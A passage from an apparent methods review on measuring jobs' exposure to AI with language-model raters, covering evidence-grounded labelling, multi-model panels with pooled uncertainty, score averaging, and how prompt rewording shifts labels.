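Luca Mouchel, Pierre Bouquet and Yossi Sheffi propose a remedy for this dependence in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, a position paper from May 2026. They want labels to be tied to outside evidence and rechecked over time, and they want other people to be able to inspect the rater's reasoning.

They built a system to show that this is feasible, using more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and about 19,000 abstracts of academic papers. For each of 18,796 occupation-task pairs, the system searches this collection with a query containing the occupation's title and description, its related work activities and the task. The first search finds passages that are similar in meaning to the query or share words with it. A second model then compares each passage with the query and reorders the list, and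 the top six passages go into the prompt.

The prompt also includes facts from O\*NET's surveys of the occupation, such as how often the job involves face-to-face discussion and how much responsibility it carries for other people's safety. The rater must split the task into subtasks, label each one, and combine them into a final label with a short rationale and a list of the sources it used. Mouchel and colleagues ran this on three open-weight models, from the Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families. They also updated the rubric so that E1 now means that an AI agent with a browser and ordinary office software could halve the time a task takes.

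The most impressive result is that grounding the prompt made the labels much less sensitive to randomness. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the label on more than 20% of the pairs with a bare prompt, but on fewer than 1.6% with the grounded prompt. This matters for projects like the Atlas, whose model labelled from a short title at a temperature of 1.0. But the retrieved articles cannot fully explain the improvement, because only about 60% of occupations had even one task for which the search found a relevant passage. Coverage was thinnest in fields such as construction and production. Where the search found nothing, the rater relied on the survey facts and its own judgement. Mouchel and colleagues had a smaller model grade how well the reasoning was grounded in the retrieved material, and it gave high marks to between 91% and 99% of the outputs. With so many gaps in the evidence,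 these marks cannot mean that evidence determined nearly every label.

To test whether the new labels were better, the researchers showed five annotators 200 pairs on which the grounded and ungrounded labels differed. The annotators saw both labels in random order, without the rationales. The majority preferred the grounded label in 70.1% of cases and the ungrounded one in 24.3%. The paper's abstract puts the preference at over 72% for both human and automatic judges, which is slightly too high for the humans. The annotators were the authors and members of their research group, and they agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.36. Typically, the bare prompt had produced E1 and the grounded prompt E0 or E2, so grounding mostly made the labels more cautious.

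A comparison with real use of Claude is less persuasive. The correlation between exposure scores and usage rose only slightly, by 3.5% for Gemma, 4% for Qwen and 9.2% for Ministral. The usage measure also isn't fully independent, because Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic built it by weighting the older rubric's task scores by each occupation's share of Claude conversations, as Yin and Ogut explain. Mouchel and colleagues cite as an advantage of grounding that it lowers scores towards actual use, but they accept elsewhere that use can lag well behind capability.

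None of these tests shows that grounding makes different models agree. The paper lists scores for the ten occupations with the most observed Claude use, and the table below gives five of them.

| Occupation | Gemma | Qwen | Ministral | 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 88.3% | 78.1% | 88.7% | 95.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 50.0% | 53.9% | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 51.5% | 39.4% | 48.5% | 89.3% |
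| Market research analysts | 78.6% | 75.4% | 83.5% | 52.5% |
| Wholesale sales representatives | 29.8% | 29.6% | 36.7% | 62.1% |

Scores for customer service representatives differ by 38 percentage points between models that had access to the same evidence. For the other nine occupations, the gap between the highest and lowest score is 7 to 17 points. These gaps are much smaller than the one for economists, whose scores were 10%, 50% and 80%, but the occupations and models are different, so grounding may not be the reason.

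### Remedies and their costs

Yin and colleagues want any study that uses model-generated scores to report results from several models. This is the easiest remedy to adopt, and a researcher with an existing prompt and regression can do it without new theory. For the Atlas, though, each additional model would mean another 2.33 million labels. The range of results can also be too wide to act on. It depends on which models the researchers chose, so it is not a confidence interval, and the truth may lie outside it. Yin and colleagues accept that the scores are still useful for showing where AI is advancing fastest, but ask governments not to base training or education plans on a single model's estimate.

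Grounding takes more work to set up and replaces some of the model's biases with those of the press. Two outlets, Yahoo and Forbes, supplied about 57% of the articles that Mouchel and colleagues collected. Using only open models may also reduce accuracy, since a stronger proprietary model might rate AI's abilities better. They accept this loss because outsiders cannot audit a proprietary model.

Replacing ratings with records of what people do with AI creates a similar problem, because the results then depend on where the records come from. Yin and Ogut kept the task ratings and the regression fixed and changed only the source of the conversation data. The employment coefficient varied by a factor of 1.9, and its sign reversed when they switched from consumer to business use of Claude. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business ones,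 but only 3.4% of US employment. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the data to match the workforce, the estimate shrank by 93% for Claude, leaving it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot.

Testing AI on actual work avoids relying on anyone's opinion. Lund and colleagues point to the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents produce acceptable results on real freelance-style projects. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agents succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Such tests go out of date quickly, and setting and grading real projects for all of O\*NET's nearly 19,000 tasks would take a huge amount of work.

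Even with a better set of raters, a researcher's choices can reverse the main finding. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares seven grounded models and calibrates their labels. Its calibrated index shows more exposure than its benchmark if only direct exposure counts, but less if tasks that need additional software or image tools are given a weight of a quarter or more.

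## The view that disagreement should be measured and carried into the results

Researchers can still use models' exposure scores when the models disagree, provided they treat the choice of model as another source of uncertainty. A regression table already reports a standard error, which shows how much an estimate might change with a different sample of workers. Researchers could similarly label the tasks with several models, rerun the analysis on each set of labels, and report how much the estimate changes.

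The most thorough attempt to measure disagreement and carry it into the results is *Nine Raters, One Index* (2026), a revision of *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), both by Henseke, Davies and colleagues. The 2025 paper introduced an index of how much language models could speed up the work that people in Britain do. The revision rebuilds the index with nine models and repeats every main analysis nine times.

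### Nine models and 1,100 cells

The index starts from the Skills and Employment Surveys, which ask British workers how important each of 44 activities is in their job. Activities such as writing long documents, persuading people or carrying heavy objects are general and mean different things in different jobs. The researchers therefore paired each activity with each of 25 broad occupation groups, making 1,100 cells, and described the occupation in the prompt.

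For each cell, a model assigns probabilities to four labels: no exposure, exposure to a chatbot alone, exposure through software built on a language model, and exposure through image tools. Work counts as exposed if it would take at least 25% less time than with existing tools, a lower threshold than the 50% in *GPTs are GPTs*. The cell's score is the chatbot probability plus half the combined probability of the software and image labels. If a model assigns 0.3 to no exposure, 0.4 to the chatbot, 0.2 to software and 0.1 to image tools, the score is 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1), or 0.55. A worker's score is the average over the 44 activities, weighted by how important that worker says each one is.

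The panel has five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna), three Google models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) and GLM 5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The models came out between 2024 and 2026.

### The four parts of a rating

Henseke and colleagues write each rating as a sum:

rating = G\* + b + δ + u

- G\* is the true exposure of the cell.
- b is error that every rater shares, for example because all the models learned from the same articles about AI.
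- δ is the rater's systematic deviation, such as one company's or one version's tendency to give high scores.
- u is idiosyncratic error, which belongs to this rater's judgement of this particular cell.

As an invented example of how these parts combine, suppose a cell's true exposure is 0.50 and every model overrates it by 0.10. A strict model generally subtracts 0.08 but adds 0.05 for this cell, giving a rating of 0.57. A lenient model generally adds 0.04 but subtracts 0.06 for this cell, giving 0.58. The two ratings nearly match, but both are too high. Averaging over many more such models would bring the rating to 0.60, which is further from the truth than either model's rating.

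Running one model repeatedly shrinks only the random part of u. Averaging over a panel shrinks both u and δ, to the extent that the panel covers different companies and versions. Neither method reduces b, and comparing the panel's ratings cannot show whether b exists, because b and G\* enter every model's rating in the same way.

In the actual ratings, three-quarters of the variance comes from differences between cells and one quarter from differences between raters. Of that quarter, 11% comes from the company, 17% from the model version, and 72% from idiosyncratic error. Adjusting each model for strictness would therefore remove at most the 28% that comes from companies and versions, and would leave the 72% that comes from differences in how models rate particular cells.

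### Which changes move the ranking

The researchers varied one feature of the rating process at a time and calculated the consistency version of the intraclass correlation. The column for one rating shows how well a single rating reproduces the ranking of the cells, and the next column shows how well the average of all the ratings compared does so.

| What changes | One rating | Average | Ratings compared |
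|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed for Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 | 0.992 | 5 |
| New random seed for GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.976 | 5 |
| Reworded prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.956 | 4 |
| Different OpenAI model | 0.841 | 0.963 | 5 |
| Different Google model | 0.745 | 0.897 | 3 |
| Different company | 0.756 | 0.903 | 3 |

Rerunning the same prompt on the same model is the easiest stability test, and it makes the labels look most reliable. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely output, makes little difference. GPT-4o's ranking at temperature zero correlated at about 0.91 with its rankings from ordinary runs, and the ordinary runs correlated with one another at about 0.90.

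The two lowest figures are surprising because they show that switching between Google's versions changes the ranking about as much as switching between companies. Each figure comes from only three models, so the small gap between them isn't meaningful, but both are clearly below the figures for a new seed. A panel of the latest model from each company would therefore miss a large source of disagreement. Ledingham and colleagues found something similar when they compared old and current models on Civil Service roles.

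### What averaging gains

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable an average of *k* ratings will be from the reliability ρ of a single one:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.75 and nine raters, the reliability of the average rating is 6.75 / 7, or 0.964. Two raters reach 0.857 and three reach 0.900, so the last six add only 0.064. For a project as large as the Global Automation Atlas, three models would be a sensible number if single ratings were this reliable. If their reliability were only 0.5, three models would reach 0.75, and it would take nine to reach 0.90.

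The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are unrelated. Five of these nine models come from OpenAI, so any tendency that OpenAI's models share would average out more slowly than the formula assumes. This makes little difference here, since applying the published variance components to the actual mix of five, three and one gives a reliability of about 0.95. A bigger problem is that the formula counts shared error as signal. Another nine models of the same sort would closely reproduce an average with a reliability of 0.96, whether or not that average is right.

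### Rankings and levels

The nine models ranked the cells in a broadly similar order, with pairwise rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.92 and a median of 0.81. But their scores gave very different estimates of how many jobs are highly exposed. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was less than 0.1% with one model and 38% with another.

These two findings fit together because job scores bunch closely. Each job's score is an average over the same 44 activities, and under Gemini 1.5 Pro the standard deviation across workers is only about 0.1. Average exposure ranges from 0.29 to 0.46 across the nine models. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the average from 0.29 to 0.46 would raise the share of jobs above 0.5 from about 2% to about 34%, without changing the order of a single job. (The lowest published share is smaller than 2%, presumably because at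 least one model bunches the jobs even more tightly.)

Changing the definition of exposure has much the same effect. When the researchers raised the required time saving from 25% to 50% and kept the rest of the prompt fixed, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was still 0.90 for cells and 0.91 for workers.

The nine models agree on the broad ranking of occupational groups but less on the ranks of individual occupations. The average higher manager, professional or technician is at the 69th percentile of exposure, and the average worker in skilled trades, personal services or sales is at the 29th. All nine models show a gap of roughly that size. Lower managers, associate professionals and clerical workers average the 65th percentile, and two of the models place them slightly above the top group. Among the 78 individual occupations,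 research and development managers rank first on average, but their rank ranges from 1st to 11th depending on the model. Media professionals rank third on average, with a range from 1st to 15th. Some of this variation comes from small samples, since the survey contains only 18 research and development managers. Ranks vary less at the bottom of the list, where every model puts construction labourers and warehouse workers among the eight least exposed occupations. The claim that professionals are more exposed than labourers is therefore reliable, but a list of the ten most exposed occupations is much less so.

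The researchers respond by converting every model's scores to percentile ranks before using them in a regression. This removes differences in how strict the models are and how widely they spread their scores. However, the ranks can't be used to answer a question many policymakers ask, which is what share of jobs scores above a given level, because a quarter of jobs are above the 75th percentile under every model by construction.

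Average exposure fell across Google's three versions, from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.29, while OpenAI's rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35, so newer models did not consistently give higher scores. This bears on the worry that later models rate tasks as exposed because their training data describes people using AI for them. Henseke and colleagues tested for this by checking whether a later model's ratings had shifted towards the activities already most common in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, after accounting for the earlier model's ratings. Five of six comparisons between versions showed no significant shift, and the exception was from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test cannot show whether that shift came from reports of AI use or from better judgement of the work.

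### Why Yin and colleagues found weaker agreement

Northwestern University quotes Yin as saying that models' rankings of at-risk jobs "barely correlate", which is hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Three differences between the studies might explain the discrepancy.

Making a model choose a single category, as the original rubric used by Yin and colleagues does, can exaggerate disagreement. Suppose one model thinks there is a 55% chance that a task is exposed to a chatbot, another thinks 45%, and both give the rest to no exposure. Their scores would be 0.55 and 0.45 if they reported probabilities. Since each has to choose one label, their scores are 1 and 0, which is the largest difference possible.

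Henseke and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the original rubric and compared the result with the same model's probability ratings. The rank correlation was 0.57, lower than between any two models in the panel. The rubric's higher threshold for time savings is unlikely to be the reason, because a version that kept the probabilities but used the rubric's 50% threshold correlated with the main ratings at 0.80. Part of the drop occurs because a rubric with three possible scores produces many ties, and ties lower a rank correlation. But the categories also lose some useful information. They were slightly worse at identifying workers who reported using AI. A randomly chosen user scored above a randomly chosen non-user 68.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the same model's probability ratings.

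The unit of analysis is another possible explanation, but a weaker one. The replication's agreement figures count identical labels on single tasks, and averages over an occupation agree more closely, as Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found with their own index. The percentage of identical labels also falls when one model is stricter than another, even if both rank the tasks in the same order. This accounts well for agreement as low as 57%, but not for Yin's remark, which is about occupations, where the task labels have already been averaged. Averaging also can't explain the British correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, which are for cells that have not yet been averaged into jobs. Those correlations may be higher partly because the British list includes physical strength and physical stamina, which every model placed at the very bottom, so part of the ranking is easy.

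That leaves the choice of models. The British panel includes no Claude model, and Claude gave the highest scores in the replication. Ledingham and colleagues report that the replication's Gemini and Claude labels had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.36. In their own panel of eight models, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.673 to 0.719 when they left out Claude Sonnet 4.6. So Claude models may well be unusual raters. However, every pair of models in that panel, including pairs with Claude, had a rank correlation of at least 0.71. Those models scored tasks in steps of 0.1 instead of choosing a category. On this finer scale, a newer Claude model ranked tasks roughly as the others did.

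The answer format looks like the most important difference between the studies. Those with high rank correlations all let models give graded answers, while the replication and the Atlas, where agreement was weaker, made models choose among a few labels. This comparison is loose because the tasks and models also differed. Henseke and colleagues tried the original rubric on only one model, and a proper test would need at least two models to label the same tasks in both formats. Until then, asking for probabilities seems worth doing because it takes very little extra work.

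### One estimate per rater, then a pooled one

Agreement on the index matters only because economists use the index to test whether exposure goes with lower pay or fewer vacancies. Henseke and colleagues therefore build the index nine times, run each regression nine times, and report all nine estimates with their minimum and maximum. They treat this range as their main evidence on how much the choice of model matters.

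They also combine the nine estimates into one, using a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for surveys with missing answers. In Rubin's method, a researcher fills in the gaps several times, analyses each completed dataset, and combines the results. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps. The pooled estimate is the plain average of the *m* separate estimates. Its variance is

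T = U + (1 + 1/m) × B

U is the average of the squared standard errors and measures ordinary sampling uncertainty. B is the variance of the *m* estimates around their average, which here measures disagreement between models. The extra 1/*m* corrects for the limited number of estimates. The square root of T is the pooled standard error.

One example is the regression of job adverts on exposure that the next part describes. Its nine estimates were 0.088, −0.015, 0.108, 0.135, −0.008, 0.136, 0.090, 0.167 and 0.143, each with a standard error of about 0.01.

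1. The average of the nine estimates is 0.094.
2. The average squared standard error, U, is about 0.00009.
3. The variance of the nine estimates, B, is about 0.0042. Multiplied by 1 + 1/9, it becomes 0.0047.
4. T is therefore about 0.0048, and its square root is 0.069.

Disagreement between the models accounts for 0.0047 of the total variance of 0.0048, or 98%. The 95% interval is about −0.06 to 0.25, so the pooled result is compatible with no association. Any one of the nine regressions alone would have given a standard error of about 0.01, and most would have looked decisive.

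The formula is deliberately conservative in using the full value of B, whereas a researcher averaging nine independent measurements of the same thing would divide B by nine. Dividing would have reduced the standard error to about 0.024 and made the pooled estimate look clearly positive. With B undivided, the standard error reflects roughly how far the estimate might move if a researcher substituted another model like these, which is the uncertainty a reader of a single-model study faces.

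Nothing guarantees, however, that 95% intervals calculated this way would contain the right answer 95% of the time. Henseke and colleagues point out that their nine indices are not imputations of missing data, and that nobody drew the nine models at random from a defined population of models. They call the formula an accounting device, meant to keep the models' disagreement in the combined result. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* similarly warns that repeated draws from a single model may vary too little to reflect the true uncertainty about a missing answer. No version of the formula can account for an error that all nine models share.

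### Pay and job adverts

When the researchers applied this method to British pay and vacancies, the choice of model made little difference for one and a great deal for the other.

For pay, they used data on 279,709 employees in the Labour Force Survey between 2017 and early 2026 to test whether the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations changed after ChatGPT appeared, compared with 2022. For job adverts, they counted new online postings by occupation, local area and quarter. The estimates in the table are in log points, where −0.020 means about 2% lower. Each estimate compares occupations one interquartile range apart in exposure, roughly the distance from the 29th percentile to the 81st.

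| Rater | Pay | New job adverts | New job adverts, allowing for telework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.020 | −0.147 | 0.088 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.021 | −0.176 | −0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.020 | −0.142 | 0.108 |
| GLM 5.2 | −0.020 | −0.105 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | −0.023 | −0.180 | −0.008 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.019 | −0.106 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.021 | −0.105 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.018 | −0.095 | 0.167 |
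| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.022 | −0.094 | 0.143 |
| Pooled (standard error) | −0.020 (0.007) | −0.128 (0.037) | 0.094 (0.069) |

Relative pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2% under every model, and all nine estimates are statistically significant. Disagreement between models accounts for less than 5% of the pooled variance. A study using any one of these models would have reached the same result.

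In a smaller survey of 6,928 workers, the nine pay estimates ranged from −0.038 to −0.065, and only four were significant. The results were mixed mainly because the small sample left every estimate close to the significance threshold. Disagreement between models made up only 14% of the pooled variance.

New job adverts also fell in more exposed occupations under all nine models. The pooled estimate is 7.4% fewer adverts for every thirty percentile points of exposure. The researchers then allowed occupations that people can do from home to follow their own path after 2022, because the end of the pandemic could have affected them for reasons unrelated to AI. With this change, the association became positive and significant for seven of the nine models. The other two estimates, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, are slightly negative and not significant. A study that used only one model could therefore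 have reported a precise positive association or none, depending on the model.

Controlling for telework makes the choice of model matter more because exposure and telework have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, so telework can account for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure (0.82 squared is 0.67). Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the variation in an index is common to all models, 10% is specific to one model, and telework absorbs 67 points of the common part. The regression is left with 23 points of common variation and the 10 specific to the model, so the model-specific share rises from 10% to about 30%.

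The same thing happened when Henseke and colleagues used their index to predict which workers use AI. Disagreement between models accounted for 38% of the pooled variance at first and 53% after they added nine other exposure measures to the regression, because those measures absorbed much of what the models agree on. Broad patterns are stable, but a regression with good controls often removes them and relies on the variation that remains.

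The range of estimates across models is a better guide to fragility than the model share of variance alone, because it shows directly whether the estimates differ only in the size of an effect or also in whether there is one. In the job-advert regression without telework, differences between models account for about 95% of the variance, yet the estimates from all nine models show a fall in adverts. The share is high because each regression uses over a million observations, which makes its sampling error so small that almost any disagreement between models will dominate.

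All nine models agree on the pay and advert results, but these results are still not evidence about AI, because both series were already moving before ChatGPT. The pay gap had narrowed since 2017, and the advantage that exposed occupations had in job adverts closed during the pandemic. The 2025 version reported that job adverts were 5.5% lower than earlier hiring patterns would predict, and suggested that displacement might already outweigh productivity gains. The 2026 version attributes neither the pay result nor the advert result to generative AI, mainly because it uses a longer history and controls for telework. Using nine raters also showed that, once the regression includes telework, the sign of the estimate depends on which model did the rating.

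### Averaging the scores first

A simpler practice is to average the models' scores for each task and run a single regression on the average. Ledingham and colleagues do this with eight models and give three reasons: one model's quirks would otherwise affect every later result, six of the eight models have downloadable weights and so will remain available to anyone repeating the study, and agreement among very different models is more informative than agreement among near-copies.

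The average of the eight models also correlated more strongly with the mean of the 15 expert reviewers (0.894) than any individual model did (0.676 to 0.874). Some of that advantage is automatic because averaging cancels errors, so the researchers made a fairer comparison. They randomly split the reviewers into groups of eight and seven, 500 times, and checked how well the eight people and the eight models each predicted the average of the other seven people. The correlation was 0.89 for the people and 0.87 for the models.

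Averaging the ratings before running a regression has a statistical advantage over running nine separate regressions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends averaging over prompts, repeated samples and models first, on the grounds that the remaining errors are smaller and closer to random, which researchers know how to correct. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.75 and its errors are random, the coefficient will be about 75% of its true size. Averaging the coefficients from nine such regressions still gives about 75%, because all nine are too small. Averaging the nine ratings first raises the reliability to 0.96 and the coefficient to about 96% of its true size.

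Using only the average of the models' scores does not show how much the result depends on which models are included. Ledingham and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation rise in a role's average exposure was associated with 10.4% fewer Civil Service job postings in the second year after ChatGPT's release. Their listed checks vary the sample, the time window, the specification and the weights on tasks, but do not rerun the regression with each model's scores. Readers therefore cannot tell whether all eight models would give a negative estimate or only some of them. The scores already exist, so running eight more regressions would take very little time. A researcher could sensibly report the regression on the average as the main result, with the separate estimates beside it.

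Averaging also improves estimates of levels less than it improves rankings. Ledingham and colleagues multiply salaries by exposure and conclude that technically exposed work in the Civil Service is worth about £7.5 billion a year, out of a salary bill of £21.1 billion. When they rescored a sample with older versions of two of their models, the average task score was about 0.1 lower. They interpret this as a sign that estimates rise as AI improves, which may be right, but a change of rater could produce the same difference. If the whole panel had scored tasks 0.1 lower, the estimate would have been about £5.4 billion.

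## Whether rewording the prompt changes the labels

The labels in a study like the Global Automation Atlas depend on both the model and the prompt, and another researcher would have worded the prompt differently. If rewording changes the labels, a country's estimated share of exposed tasks could depend on whether the prompt says "assess" or "judge". A paraphrase test keeps the model and the tasks fixed and changes only the wording of the prompt. Henseke and colleagues found a reliability of 0.845 in their test, which suggests that rewording changes labels about as much as switching between OpenAI models. Other studies' results range from almost no effect to a collapse in agreement, partly because some of them measured the effect of wording together with other effects.

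### How to run the test

A sound test has five steps:

1. Write several rewordings. Different people or different models should write them, because one writer's versions will share habits.
2. Compare each version with the original line by line, and check that it keeps every label, definition, threshold and output rule.
3. Draw a random sample of items from the full list.
4. Run the original and each rewording at least twice on those items, with the same model version and settings.
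5. Compare the agreement between different wordings with the agreement between repeats of the same wording.

Rewording a prompt can improve labels on a hand-picked sample but worsen them on the full dataset. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) revised a prompt for matching product listings from two shops and tested it on 117 hand-picked pairs. The revision corrected 28 of 67 earlier errors and introduced an error in only one of the other 50 pairs. On all 2,194 pairs, it made the results worse, and the share of true matches that the model found fell from 90.2% to 84.6%.

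The repeats matter because a model can change its answer when nothing in the prompt has changed. Suppose it labels a task exposed with probability *p* under the original wording and *q* under the new one. Two runs of the original agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two runs of the new wording agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². One run of each agrees with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting this last figure from the average of the first two gives

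average agreement within a wording − agreement between wordings = (p − q)²

Subtracting the agreement between the two wordings from the average agreement between repeats of each wording cancels the random variation, and the result is zero only if the rewording leaves the probability of each label unchanged. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and picks the first with probability 0.9 under the original wording and 0.6 under the rewording. Repeats of the original agree 82% of the time and repeats of the rewording 52%, which averages 67%. The two wordings agree with each other 58% of the time, so the change in wording accounts for 9 points. A researcher who repeated only the original would compare 82% with 58% and wrongly attribute 24 points to the wording.

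Squaring hides the direction of the change, so it also helps to report the share of tasks labelled exposed under each wording. A rewording that changes 5% of tasks to exposed and another 5% to not exposed leaves that share the same, while one that changes 10% to exposed raises it by 10 percentage points.

### How much labels vary with an unchanged prompt

When the question is easy, a model's labels can vary very little between runs of the same prompt. Shrestha gave GPT-4o-mini the same 200 product pairs five times, at a temperature of 0.7, and asked each time whether the two listings described the same product. The model gave the same answer in all five runs for 99% of pairs, and average agreement was 99.7%. When repeated runs agree this closely, almost any change in the labels after a rewording would be due to the wording.

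Harder questions give a very different baseline. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade text, such as by scoring a chatbot's reply for quality. They ran fixed prompts five times on 100 samples per model. Fleiss' kappa across the five runs was 0.89 with the temperature near zero, but 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. A researcher who reworded a prompt at the higher temperature and found a kappa of 0.39 could easily blame the new wording for disagreement that also occurs when the prompt stays the same.

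These two baselines differ widely even though they used the same temperature, so researchers have to measure a baseline on their own items instead of taking one from another study. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random variation, but if the real labels came from a higher temperature, it also means testing a different rater from the one that produced them.

### The Atlas's three rewordings

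Garg and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write three new versions of the Atlas prompt. These kept the field names, allowed values, numeric thresholds and consistency rules, but changed the wording, sentence structure and section order. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, which produced the original labels, then relabelled 1,000 tasks with each version. The sample had 250 tasks from each original exposure level, so half were originally labelled exposed. Chance agreement on exposed status is therefore 50%, however many tasks a rewording labels as exposed.

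| Rewording | Agreement with the original on exposed status | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First | 88.7% | 0.77 |
| Second | 87.0% | 0.74 |
| Third | 84.3% | 0.69 |

Rewording the prompt left the labels within one level of the original for 96% to 98% of tasks. It changed the exposed status of 113 to 157 tasks in 1,000. Switching to gpt-5.4-mini changed exposed status more often, bringing agreement down to 75.1%.

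Some labels would have changed even without rewording, but Garg and colleagues report no repeat of the unchanged prompt, so the number is unknown. They give a temperature of 1.0 for the country-by-country labels. If the paraphrase test used the same setting, random variation could be large. If repeated runs of the unchanged prompt agreed 95% of the time, the wording would account for roughly 6 to 11 percentage points of disagreement, but if they agreed only 88% of the time, it would account for almost none. Repeating the prompt would have taken 1,000 requests in a project that made 2.3 million. The team did ask a model three times whether a task belongs to a given industry and found 96.6% average agreement, but that is a simpler yes-or-no question.

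The results suggest that the wording still had some effect. If it had none, the labels from the three rewordings would match the original labels equally often, apart from sampling error. The match rates for the first and third rewordings differ by 4.4 points, nearly three times the standard error of that difference.

The labels from the three rewordings were within one level of each other on all but about two tasks (99.8%). But each rewording's label was two or more levels away from the original prompt's label on 2% to 4% of tasks, so in most of those cases the original label must be the outlier.

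Part of the explanation may be how Garg and colleagues chose the sample. If level 3 is rare, some of the 250 tasks picked for having that label probably got it by chance. A fresh run would tend to give those tasks their usual label even under the same prompt, so the rewordings would agree with each other but not with the original. But this selection can multiply the rate of large differences by at most the ratio of the most common level's share to the rarest level's. In the country-by-country labels, that ratio is 34.5 to 7.5, or 4.6, which would raise 0.2% to about 0.9%, well below the observed 2% to 4%. This limit is rough because 0.2% is only two tasks and the labels made without a country may have a different mix of levels.

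A likelier cause is a change common to all three rewordings. GPT-5.4 wrote all of them from the same text and may have tidied it in the same way each time. For instance, the rule that merely helpful technology does not count as exposure appears in several places in the original prompt, and stating it only once may weaken its effect. The original run could also have differed in another way, such as its date. Running the unchanged prompt again alongside the rewordings would have shown whether the wording was the cause. If the new labels had matched those from the rewordings rather than the original ones, the wording would not have been the cause.

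Labels next to the threshold, levels 1 and 2, make up half of the sample but 58% of the Atlas's country-by-country labels. Agreement on the full list may therefore be a little lower than the headline percentages.

### Scores for stability across many wordings

Three rewordings from one writer are a small sample of the prompts that researchers might have written. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, used 20 per task, ten formal and ten conversational, and proposed a measure called inter-prompt reliability. Its building block is the pairwise agreement rate between two prompts *i* and *j*, which is the share of items that get the same label from both. For graded labels, a version with partial credit averages this quantity over all items:

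1 − |sᵢ − sⱼ| / D

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores and D is the largest possible difference between them. Twenty prompts make 190 pairs. The mean over the pairs measures how well the wordings agree overall, and the standard deviation measures how much agreement varies from pair to pair.

Liu tested GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model at a temperature of zero. The first task was sorting 500 questions into six types by the answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a description. On average, GPT-4o mini gave 71% of questions the same label under two different wordings of the prompt. If the six types were equally common, that would be a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.65. GPT-4o mini's accuracy against the reference labels ranged from 54.6% with the worst wording to 80.8% with the best, and Llama's ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%.

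The second task was to grade 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. The pairwise rates on this task varied by only about 3 percentage points. Liu concludes that a model's factual knowledge keeps its answers stable when the wording changes.

This reading is too generous. The second task used the formula with partial credit, under which two raters who guess at random on a six-step scale score 61%, so the rates have less room to vary. When Liu counted only identical labels, pairs of wordings agreed on 46% to 71% of statements. The standard deviation was still fairly low, at 0.05 to 0.06, but this means only that pairs of wordings agreed at similar rates. It would be zero if every pair agreed on exactly half the items.

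The two prompts also differed in a way unrelated to knowledge: the truthfulness prompt defined each grade, whereas the question-sorting prompt only listed the category names. Without a definition, a model may well apply a label such as "entity" differently when the prompt is reworded. Van Weesep and colleagues saw labels of laboratory tests change when they removed the definitions, so the missing definitions could explain at least some of the contrast.

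Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) proposed prompt stability scoring, which treats each run of a prompt as a separate coder and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the runs agree. They calculate alpha once for repeats of the same prompt and again for a set of automatic paraphrases. This has two advantages over Liu's measure. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, and the score for repeats provides a baseline for the score for paraphrases. Their method also makes the paraphrases progressively looser, so a researcher can see how much the wording has to change before the labels change. With the loosest paraphrases, though, a falling score may only mean that the prompts no longer describe the same task.

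Researchers can also use either measure to see how much they gain by combining wordings. Liu gave each question the label that most prompts in a group produced. Agreement between groups rose from 71% for single prompts to nearly 90% for groups of five and 95% for groups of ten. Some of that rise may come from overlap between the groups, because two random groups of ten from the same 20 prompts share five prompts on average. Liu points out that voting cannot correct an error that most wordings produce.

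### People given the same rewordings

Wording affects human annotators too, so some instability may come from the question rather than the model. Subasic and colleagues checked this by giving people and models the same reworded instructions.

Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each grading prompt, and human reviewers checked that they kept the intended meaning. Five models then graded texts from 12 datasets using the original prompt and all four rewordings, with the temperature near zero. For comparison, ten experienced freelancers graded 650 items. At least three people graded each item, and the wording varied between them.

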